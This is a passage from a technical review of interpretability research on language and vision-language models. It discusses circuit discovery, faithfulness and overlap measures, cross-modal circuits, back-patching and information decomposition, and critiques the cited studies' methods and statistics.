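Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, avoids this by averaging the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupted prompt's token embeddings $z'$ to the clean prompt's embeddings $z$:

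$$\hat{e}_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}.$$

In the toy case with $m = 5$, if the activation rises evenly along the line, it takes the values 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradients at these values are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6. The score is therefore $-2 \times 0.6 = -1.2$, reasonably close to the true effect of $-1$.

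The highest-scoring parts of the model become the circuit. Rai and colleagues average each edge's score over 600 prompts and keep the top 5% of edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) instead takes the top 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the nodes that appear in at least half of these per-prompt circuits.

Researchers then check the circuit's faithfulness. They run the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ replaced by activations from the corrupted run, and compute

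$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Now $m$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 in the full model, $-1$ with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. Faithfulness is above 1 when $m$ is higher for the circuit than for the full model, and below 0 when it is lower for the circuit than with everything replaced.

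Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, Li and Subramani set the circuit's outputs to zero and measure the drop in accuracy. They compare this with the drop from ablating a random set of components of the same size, with the same mix of heads and feed-forward blocks.

### How overlap depends on the unit

Early comparisons suggested that the circuits for different tasks overlap heavily. As Li and Subramani recount, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium the circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. Merullo and colleagues, among others, took such overlap as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. But two circuits could also share a component because every task needs it.

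The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Its value depends on the size of the unit. Imagine a model whose feed-forward blocks have 100 neurons each. Task A depends on 10 neurons in each of blocks 1, 2 and 3, and task B on 10 neurons in each of blocks 1, 2 and 4. Three neurons serve both tasks. Counting blocks gives

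$$J = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5,$$

and counting neurons gives

$$J = \frac{3}{30 + 30 - 3} \approx 0.05.$$

Choosing neurons at random from blocks 1 and 2 would produce two shared neurons on average, so the neuron count suggests almost no sharing beyond chance. Both figures describe the same model.

Li and Subramani found this pattern in real models. They compared the circuits of six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. In the two Gemma-2 models, the component-level circuits of any two tasks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.62 to 1.00. At the level of single neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in all five models, except between the two halves of ARC, where it was 0.35 to 0.56.

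Much of the overlap in Gemma-2 arises because its circuits consist mostly of feed-forward blocks, and the model has few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 feed-forward blocks. The top 10% amounts to 24 components, of which 20 to 24 on average are feed-forward blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, a Jaccard overlap of 0.85. In the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits consist mostly of heads, the average overlap was 0.45 to 0.49. This is still far above the overlap of about 0.05 expected between two random tenths of a model's components.

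In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. One of the three shared heads sent 76% of its attention from the final position to the beginning-of-text token. Another attended to the tokens relevant to each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in indirect object identification. This head seems to retrieve information for many tasks, so one can learn little about either task from its presence in both circuits.

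Counting active neurons differently gives a result that seems to contradict the low neuron overlap. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 tasks through Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B and called a neuron active for a task if its average activation exceeded a small threshold. Most of the neurons active for one task were also active for others, and some were active for all 15.

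But activity and attribution measure different things. The first factor in the EAP-IG formula is the difference in a neuron's activation between the clean and corrupted runs, so even a highly active neuron scores zero if it is equally active in both. For example, a neuron that responds to punctuation could be active in all 15 tasks and belong to none of their circuits. Wang and colleagues suggest that neurons active in the same tasks represent "basic abilities" that tasks combine. Activation counts alone can't establish this, because they don't show whether performance on any of the tasks would drop without those neurons.

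### Ablating another task's circuit

Li and Subramani tested this by ablation. For each task $A$, they measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when they ablated the task's own circuit, and then repeated this with the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

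A gap near zero means any other task's circuit would have done about as much damage. The table gives results for circuits found with EAP-IG.

| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with a random set, as a share of the original accuracy (mean) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
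| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component-level circuits matter a good deal to the model, but they aren't specific to their tasks. Ablating the addition circuit makes addition collapse, but ablating one of the other five circuits instead does nearly the same damage, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the circuit is specific to addition. Replacing the ablated outputs with averages instead of zeros hardly changes the results, with gaps of 1.6 and 36.1 points.

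Addition has some components of its own. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not in the other task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% of theirs. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to.

The neuron-level gap is evidence for separate parts, although the circuits being compared differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard half of ARC contains about 170 neurons, and the other tasks' circuits contain about 2,600 on average. On the two ARC tasks and the colour questions, ablating a task's own neurons removed 55 to 72% of its accuracy, and ablating another task's removed 26 to 31%, even though one would expect larger circuits to do more damage. The separation is substantial but partial, since ablating another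 task's neurons still removed over a quarter of the accuracy.

Neuron-level circuits barely describe the task. The neurons that recur in at least half of the prompts make up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit. In indirect object identification, ablating these neurons does not change accuracy.

Sparse autoencoder features gave a similar result in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features common to the prompts left the model with perfect accuracy, but ablating the top 10% of each prompt's own features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but each prompt's own set was several times larger than the common one, which could also explain its larger effect.

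### One circuit with two mechanisms

The workflow described above always returns one circuit, whatever the prompts contain. Rai and colleagues checked what happens when half the prompts come from one task and half from another. One of their pairs was addition and entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box (a key in box D and a rose in box C, say) and the model must name the object in one of them. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits containing 5% of the edges:

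| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

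The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it is two circuits merged under one size limit, which a high faithfulness score does not reveal. Of these edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found that 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the single-task circuits across all the task pairs, proportions, models and scoring methods they tried. Two circuits with 5% of the model's edges each can cover at most 10% of them, so randomly chosen edges would almost never overlap this much.

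Some pairs of tasks separate more cleanly than others. The entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.50 on indirect object identification, so those two tasks may share part of a mechanism. Merging also depends on the scoring method. With plain attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, merging appeared in seven of nine pairs. Addition and entity binding were one of the exceptions. Their mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone. As an independent check, Rai and colleagues ablated every edge of GPT-2 Small individually for one pair of tasks and also found merging.

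Just as a circuit can contain two mechanisms for two tasks, it can contain two for what a researcher calls a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the vocabulary, and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. They counted a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded sampling noise, typically about 0.06, so some failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

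Their remedy is to score the edges for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. On mixtures of different tasks, no cluster mixed tasks, even though the method had no access to the task labels. In GPT-2 Small it also split two tasks into seven clusters, so the number of clusters isn't a count of mechanisms. The method was less reliable within single tasks. Of the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, four showed a clear boundary between the clusters' circuits, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

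### Several circuits for one task

The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding contains only 43% of the addition circuit (the 28% in both single-task circuits plus the 15% in the addition circuit alone). These percentages apply to the addition circuit because all three circuits have the same number of edges. The mixed circuit's faithfulness on addition is still 0.92, so more than half of the addition circuit was replaceable, and a task may have more than one circuit.

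In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible sub-network on its own. They found 85 that always gave the right answer, and each of these allowed several hundred interpretations of what its neurons compute. This is possible because exclusive-or has many equivalent formulas with different intermediate steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

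Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, so the count may overstate the number of different mechanisms. But Méloux and colleagues report that even choosing the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network on more logic gates at once, the number fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. They had expected this because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. If the same held for language models, sharing layers between tasks would make each task's circuit easier to identify, but these networks are far too small to show that it does.

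Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2. They trained an on-off switch for every edge until a small set of edges could do indirect object identification with all the others set to zero. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. If $R$ is the first set, $N$ the number of edges in the model and $p_e$ the probability that the switch for edge $e$ is on, the penalty is proportional to

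$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e \in R} p_e.$$

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the correct name higher in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The set of edges common to all the circuits kept shrinking over 20 searches. One circuit had only three edges, and searches still found good circuits when any one of the three was excluded.

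Chen and colleagues conclude that many coexisting mechanisms support the task in GPT-2's normal operation, rather than serving as backups that start working only after damage. They have strong evidence that alternative circuits exist, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses them. When they removed the first circuit's edges and left the rest of GPT-2 running, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges shared by both circuits are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is disabled.

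The accuracy test is also lenient, since a circuit only has to rank one name above another to pass. A search over tens of thousands of switches may well assemble a path that passes but the full model never relies on. This is less of a concern for circuits found by attribution patching, because their scores come from the intact model's behaviour.

The choice of method can also change the circuit considerably, even without a deliberate search for alternatives. Li and Subramani repeated their study with relevance patching, which changes how the gradient is computed. For the same task, the component-level circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average overlap of 0.23, well below the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use separate streams, unless the same method gives clearly higher overlap for two sets of prompts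 from one task. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits worked on each other and 0.45 for pairs where neither did. Such a small difference between pairs that behave so differently is a reason to test transfer directly when one circuit comes from image prompts and the other from text.

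## The same question asked of an image and of a text

A vision-language model can count the bananas in a photograph or in a written list. The question and the answer are the same in both cases, so comparing the two runs can show whether the model has one reasoning stream for counting or a separate one for each modality. Two papers suggest nearly opposite results for such a comparison.

### A shared space, or no circuits at all

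*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model maps every kind of input into one space of meanings. The early layers translate a Chinese sentence, a sum or a picture into this space, the middle layers compute there, and the last layers translate the result into the form required for the output. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a "hub" in the brain integrates information from sight, hearing and other sources.

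To test this, let $h(x)$ be the hidden state in some layer at the end of the input $x$. If $y$ means the same as $x$ and $u$ is unrelated, the hypothesis predicts that

$$\cos\big(h(x), h(y)\big) > \cos\big(h(x), h(u)\big).$$

In language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the hidden states for 5,260 Chinese sentences were on average more similar to those for their English translations than to those for other English sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The hidden state for "5+3" was also more similar to that for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. Wu and colleagues report the same tendency for code, images and audio, and they could change a model's output on other kinds of input by intervening with English words. In a related approach, *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* takes a direction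 for "red" from a text-only model and applies it at the image positions of a vision-language model that is given a yellow-orange image.

An image and a text can pass the similarity test even when their hidden states have little in common. Suppose the hidden state for a picture of a cat has an image-only part of length 3 and a part of length 1 that means "cat". The hidden state for the word "cat" has the same "cat" part and a text-only part of length 3. If all these parts are orthogonal, the cosine between the two states is $1/10 = 0.1$, while the cosine between the picture's state and that of an unrelated word is 0. The pair passes, although 90% of each state's squared length is specific to one modality. Passing rules out completely separate spaces, but it doesn't show which components write to the shared part or read from it.

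In the position paper *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) is much more sceptical and claims, for three reasons, that there is "no analog to 'circuits' in multimodal models". Such models often join different networks for different modalities, with no common unit to compare. The layers that combine modalities mix their information so thoroughly that changing one has unpredictable effects. The influence of one modality on another also spreads over many pathways that researchers can't separate.

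Agarwal mostly argues for this claim instead of testing it. The paper does apply the logit lens to a model that combines text with graphs. The logit lens converts a middle layer's hidden state into next-token predictions, and at the graph positions these predictions stay the same from layer to layer. That is a reason to distrust the logit lens on graphs, but it has little bearing on whether a vision-language model has circuits.

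### Five questions in two forms

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues looked for such circuits directly in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They wrote a text version and an image version of five tasks:

- counting the objects of one kind, in a list of seven words or a generated picture
- solving an arithmetic problem with two numbers, as text or as large black digits on a white background
- naming the colour of one of four objects from its position in the scene
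- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, such as an athlete's sport, from a name or a photograph
- deciding whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, from a caption or a generated picture

They removed photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a basketball. The table gives each model's accuracy with images and, in brackets, how many points higher (+) or lower (−) it was with text:

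| Task | Qwen2-7B-VL | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 70.9% (+8.4) | 66.1% (−16.8) | 73.4% (+15.9) |
| Arithmetic | 67.6% (+31.6) | 22.7% (+3.0) | 87.5% (+11.5) |
| Colour by position | 74.2% (+12.6) | 80.6% (−3.2) | 46.0% (+30.1) |
| Factual recall | 68.1% (+5.4) | 45.0% (+38.4) | 66.5% (+14.2) |
| Sentiment | 92.6% (+4.8) | 69.7% (+28.6) | 92.6% (+6.1) |

Text does better in 13 of the 15 pairs and leads by an average of 12.7 points across all 15. The study aimed to explain this gap.

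All three are adapter models, but their training differs. The language model in Qwen2-7B-VL began as a text-only model, while the one in Gemma 3 was pre-trained on both text and images. Nikankin and colleagues claim that even models trained on both modalities at once develop separate circuits, based on evidence from Gemma. They did not test a native multimodal model without a separate image encoder.

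### How many components the circuits share

They divided each prompt into three groups of positions. The data positions hold the image or the text that describes it, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last one, where the model produces its answer. A circuit component is an attention head or a feed-forward neuron at a particular position, so the same head at two positions counts as two components.

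They scored the components with attribution patching and integrated gradients, and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80% on held-out prompts. The text circuits contained 1 to 20% of the model's components and the image circuits 3 to 20%. For answers with several tokens, they scored only the first token. Since these models write numbers digit by digit, the arithmetic circuit explains the first digit of the answer and may leave out components needed for the later digits.

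Larger circuits overlap more by chance. The researchers therefore compared the Jaccard index $J$ of the two circuits with $J_r$, the index for two random sets of the same sizes:

$$\frac{J - J_r}{1 - J_r}.$$

This is 0 when the circuits overlap no more than random sets would, and 1 when they are identical. They calculated it separately for heads and neurons, because there are far more neurons, and averaged the two. (At the data positions they compared only which heads and neurons appeared, ignoring position, because no single word corresponds to a single piece of an image.)

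The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The query result is the surprising one, because the model processes practically the same words at those positions in both versions. On a simple reading of the hub hypothesis, the picture and the list should have become similar enough by the middle layers for the same components to handle the question.

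But a normalised overlap of 12% may be higher than it sounds. The formula treats $J = 1$ as the maximum, and two circuits of different sizes can't reach it. Gemma's counting circuits contain 5% of the components for text and 20% for images. Even if the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit, $J$ would be $5/20 = 0.25$. Two random sets of these sizes have a $J_r$ of about 0.04, so the highest possible score is

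$$\frac{0.25 - 0.04}{1 - 0.04} \approx 0.22.$$

These sizes are for whole circuits. The query parts may be closer in size, because much of an image circuit's extra size comes from its many image positions. Still, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one would be easier to interpret. Position also affects the overlap, because a head that does the same job one word later in the image version doesn't count as shared.

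It is also unclear how much overlap to expect when the modality stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed but changed the statistics of the inputs. The resulting circuits differed in structure and appeared specialised, but the paper concludes, as its title indicates, that they reflect one mechanism. Switching from text to images changes the inputs far more, and Nikankin and colleagues do not report how much the circuits for two text versions of a task overlap, so there is no baseline for comparison.

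### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the separate components serve different functions. On the text prompts, they kept the text circuit's data and generation parts, replaced its query part with the image circuit's, and ablated everything else, as in an ordinary faithfulness test. They did the reverse on the image prompts, averaged the two scores, and repeated the procedure for the data and generation parts.

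This swap test only changes which components stay active, and those components process whatever prompt the model receives. It doesn't move any activations from one run to the other.

The scores again need a scale. The upper end is the faithfulness of the original circuit, and the lower end is its faithfulness when random components replace the part under test. Say these are 0.85 and 0.25, and the exchanged circuit scores 0.75. The normalised result is

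$$\frac{0.75 - 0.25}{0.85 - 0.25} \approx 0.83.$$

Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect on any of the five tasks, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the random level. The researchers conclude that the model's processing of the data is specific to the modality, but that the different components it uses afterwards do equivalent work. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a task vector from text examples also works on images.

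Components shared by the two query parts could also explain why the exchange succeeds at the query positions. If each part has 100 components, a Jaccard index of 0.12 means that they share about 21. If the model relies mainly on those 21, the exchange would succeed because it leaves them in place. A random replacement would contain few of them and would fail, as the researchers found. Repeating the exchange without the shared components would distinguish between the two explanations.

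If the exchange still worked, it would show that the image circuit's components are sufficient for the text task, but not that the model normally uses them for it. Chen and colleagues found competing circuits with several discovery methods and on several text tasks besides indirect object identification. The separate components at the query positions may therefore reflect general redundancy in these models rather than a division between vision and language.

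The failure at the data positions is harder to dismiss, because the researchers kept the exchanged components active at every data position, which leaves more of the model working than matching positions exactly would. Even so, the text components did no better than random ones when the data was an image.

Nikankin and colleagues infer from the swap test that the difference in processing at the data positions is the main cause of the accuracy gap. But the swap fails in all five tasks, including two in which Pixtral-12B is more accurate with images than with text, so a failed swap does not by itself show that the image processing is worse. To show that the difference causes errors, one has to change the image processing and see whether the answers improve.

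### Putting later image states into earlier layers

They first measured how similar the image and text data are inside the model. For each image position, they took the highest cosine similarity with any data position in the matching text prompt at the same layer, then averaged over the image positions. The similarity rose with depth, at different rates in the three models, and often became high only after the query positions had collected information from the image.

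(This measure has no unrelated prompt as a baseline, unlike the one in the semantic hub study. If all hidden states become more alike in later layers, the similarity would rise even between a picture of bananas and a list of sums.)

If the image states take on a useful form too late, supplying them earlier should help. The researchers did this with back-patching:

1. Run the model on the image prompt and record the hidden states at all image positions in one, three or five neighbouring layers.
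2. Run the model on the same prompt again, and overwrite the image positions in an equal number of earlier layers with the recorded states.
3. Let the second run continue to the answer.

For Gemma's counting task, the best setting moved the states from layers 35–37 into layers 4–6. The image positions then passed through about 30 layers a second time, and the query positions could use the later states almost from the start. Since the image comes before the question, the recorded states contain no information about the question.

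Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 points, or about 32% of the gap between images and text by the paper's estimate. The gains varied widely. Pixtral's sentiment score rose by 17.8 points, while Qwen's scores rose by 0.3 points on factual recall and 0.6 on colours. Excluding Pixtral's sentiment result, the average gain over the other 14 cases is about 3.7 points.

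To test whether the benefit came from the extra computation rather than the greater similarity to text, the researchers ran a control that applied the same procedure to the text prompts, whose data is already text. The gain was smaller than for images in roughly 79% of cases. In factual recall, however, the control did better in over half of the layer combinations for both Qwen and Gemma.

This control has a ceiling problem, because Qwen and Gemma already answer at least 99% of the arithmetic prompts correctly in text and no intervention could add more than one percentage point. With images, Qwen could gain up to 32 points. Extra computation could therefore be equally useful in both versions and still produce a larger gain for images. A comparison on tasks where the text version is as difficult as the image version would be more convincing.

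Repeating the back-patching up to ten times lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. The researchers suggest that repeated passes make the hidden states increasingly unlike those the layers were trained on. The result doesn't isolate the role of similarity to text.

### Choosing the layers

The 4.6-point gain comes from the best setting for each model and task, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing that setting. The 75%/25% split applies to finding and evaluating circuits. If the researchers chose the layers on the same prompts they used to measure the gain, part of the gain comes from picking the setting that happened to score best on those prompts.

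How large could this effect be? According to the paper, the recorded layers come from the upper half of the model and the overwritten ones from the lower half. For Qwen2-7B-VL, with 28 layers, this gives 195 pairs and, with three window sizes, 585 settings. (The actual search must have been different. Qwen's best settings include a move from layer 20 to 15 and another from layer 11 to 7, and no midpoint puts layer 15 in the lower half and layer 11 in the upper.)

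Imagine that back-patching changes 10% of the answers, and that each change is equally likely to turn a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. The true benefit is then zero. With $n$ prompts, the standard deviation of the measured gain is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.1\,n}}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{n}}.$$

The sentiment task has 245 image prompts, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points. By chance alone, the best of 585 independent settings would typically be about 3.1 standard deviations above zero, an apparent gain of more than 6 points. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the settings aren't independent and the gain expected from chance is probably lower. Chance could still plausibly account for the sentiment gains of 2.1 points in Qwen and 5.5 in Gemma, but not for the gain of 17.8 in Pixtral.

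Better evidence comes from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. On 3,000 random questions, back-patching raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.2% in Qwen, from 62.2 to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7 to 70.3% in Gemma. The researchers seem to have searched for the best settings on these questions too. But by the same calculation, luck would account for a gain of only about 1.8 points with 3,000 questions, and all three gains are well above that. So back-patching probably improves the models' answers about images. The size of the benefit is less certain, and so is the claim that it closes a third of the gap.

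It is also unclear why back-patching improves performance. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that the value vectors at image positions, which attention passes on to other positions, already contain enough information for several demanding perception tasks. If so, some errors must arise because the model uses that information poorly. Back-patching changes both the form of the image states and when the question positions can use them, so a higher score doesn't show which change mattered. The gains were small in factual recall, where Nikankin and colleagues suspect that identifying the person or landmark requires more processing at the question positions.

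### What is left of the sceptical claim

The circuits are a counterexample to Agarwal's claim in its general form. In adapter models, the same heads and neurons process image and text positions, so researchers have a common unit to compare, at least after the image encoder. Ablating everything outside a circuit also had reasonably predictable effects, since every image circuit kept over 80% of the model's performance on new prompts.

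The objection that the computation is spread out still has some merit. In 7 of the 15 image cases, the circuit contains 20% of all components, and a fifth of a 12-billion-parameter model is hard to describe as a mechanism that anyone understands. Smaller circuits might have been enough, though. Pixtral's circuit for factual recall from images has a faithfulness of 94.6%, far above the required 80%, which suggests that the search skipped some intermediate sizes.

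Agarwal's main concern is how modalities influence each other, which the five tasks test only in a limited way. The image version of the counting task needs both modalities, because the question specifies which objects in the picture to count, but only the picture contains evidence about them. In Agarwal's example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a written report, either of which might support the answer. A circuit for counting bananas in a picture doesn't show how a model would weigh the X-ray against the report.

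Models can differ greatly in which source they follow when an image and a text disagree. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) pairs images of simple objects with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. A researcher could find a faithful circuit for each modality in both models and still be unable to predict this difference.

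Agarwal proposes tests for explanations that would cover such cases. One is to keep only what the explanation identifies as important, and then to remove only that. The faithfulness score in the circuit study corresponds to the first half. The second half would mean ablating the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model fails. Another test replaces one modality $m$ with a neutral input, such as a blank image. If this changes the model's output by $\Delta f_m$ and the explanation for that modality by $\Delta E_m$, Agarwal requires that

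$$\Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m\, \Delta f_m - \beta_m,$$

with constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \geq 0$. An explanation fails if it hardly changes when the output changes a lot. Agarwal says that the condition also stops an explanation from overstating a modality's role, but the inequality sets only a lower limit. If the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f_m$ is zero, and a heatmap that highlights the lungs in the real X-ray and vanishes for the blank one passes. Catching that error would require an upper limit as well.

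The paired tasks also leave out problems for which a picture is the more natural format, such as finding a route through a building, and problems with several images. Nikankin and colleagues chose simple tasks because current open models did too badly on harder visual reasoning for circuit analysis to be very meaningful. The answers are also all single words. When a model writes a paragraph about a photograph, it generates many tokens, some of which depend on the image and some mostly on the preceding words. A circuit that ends at the first token of the answer can't show whether the model uses the image again for later tokens.

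## Following image information through the layers of LLaVA and Chameleon

Circuits show which components a model needs to process an image or a text, but not what information passes between the two. When LLaVA answers a question about a photograph, visual information has to move from several hundred image positions to the one position that produces the answer. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tries to trace this movement in two LLaVA models by measuring, at every layer, how much the image positions and the text positions each reveal about the answer. (This is a different Wu from the one who proposed the semantic hub hypothesis.) The paper concludes that the models translate visual evidence into language and then compute the answer almost entirely in language. Other experiments support the translation, but the paper's percentages are poor evidence for it.

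### Splitting information into four parts

The method is partial information decomposition, or PID. Let $X_V$ be a summary of the image positions at some layer, $X_L$ a summary of the text positions, and $Y$ the answer. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. PID splits the information that the two summaries carry together:

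$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.$$

$R$ is the redundant part, $U_V$ and $U_L$ are the parts unique to the image and text summaries, and $S$ is the synergistic part. The image summary alone carries $R + U_V$, and the text summary alone carries $R + U_L$. Since mutual information alone can't fix all four parts, Wu and colleagues define the redundant one as

$$R = \min\{I(X_V;Y),\ I(X_L;Y)\}.$$

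If the image summary carries 3 bits, the text summary 5, and the two together 6, then $R = 3$, $U_V = 0$, $U_L = 2$ and $S = 1$. The rule is simple but crude. If the answer consists of two coin tosses and each source reveals a different one, the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the sources have nothing in common.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) that handles this case better. It considers every joint distribution $Q$ that preserves each source's own relationship with the answer, and sets

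$$U_1 = \min_Q I_Q(X_1; Y \mid X_2).$$

The unique information of source 1 is the least information it can add to source 2. With the two coin tosses, each source has one bit of unique information.

### From hidden states to bits

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and represents a picture with 576 image positions. At each layer, Wu and colleagues average the hidden states of the image positions into one vector and those of the question positions into another. They then estimate the four parts in three steps:

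1. Reduce each vector with principal component analysis, keeping the directions that account for 95% of the variance.
2. Train a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, to reshape the data into a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. Calculate mutual information from the correlation $\rho$, using the Gaussian formula $I(A;B) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, and apply the rule for $R$.

The questions come from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs. Wu and colleagues use six question types that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had studied in LLaVA in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, and keep only questions that the models answer correctly. The table shows Wu and colleagues' results in bits for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with example questions from Zhang and colleagues.

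| Example question | $R$ | $U_L$ | $U_V$ | $S$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 19.03 |
| Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 31.99 |
| Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 20.11 |
| What is common to the bike and the dog? | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 25.60 |
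| Are there either women or men that are running? | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 13.62 |
| In which part of the image is the dog? | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 23.32 |

Wu and colleagues classify an average of about 82% of the information as "language-unique" and about 6% as "vision-unique". The vision-unique part peaks in layer 0 or 1 and then declines, while the language-unique part dips around layer 13 and climbs steeply from about layer 19. They call this pattern "modal transduction".

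LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses up to four times as many image positions, gave much the same curves, with an average correlation of 0.96 across layers. This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that it is correct. The two models have the same image encoder and closely related language models, and any systematic error in the estimator would affect both.

The checks in the next three subsections are not in the paper. They rely mainly on its published formulas and tables.

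### Text positions are not text evidence

Saying which part of an image the dog is in requires looking at the image. Yet for this type of question the table gives 97% language-unique information and no vision-unique information, and Wu and colleagues label the task "pure language" in their knockout results. Their measure uses position, out of the three meanings of "stream". "Language-unique" means that the averaged question positions predict $Y$ in a way that the averaged image positions do not, and by the last layer the question positions have had about thirty opportunities to receive information from the image.

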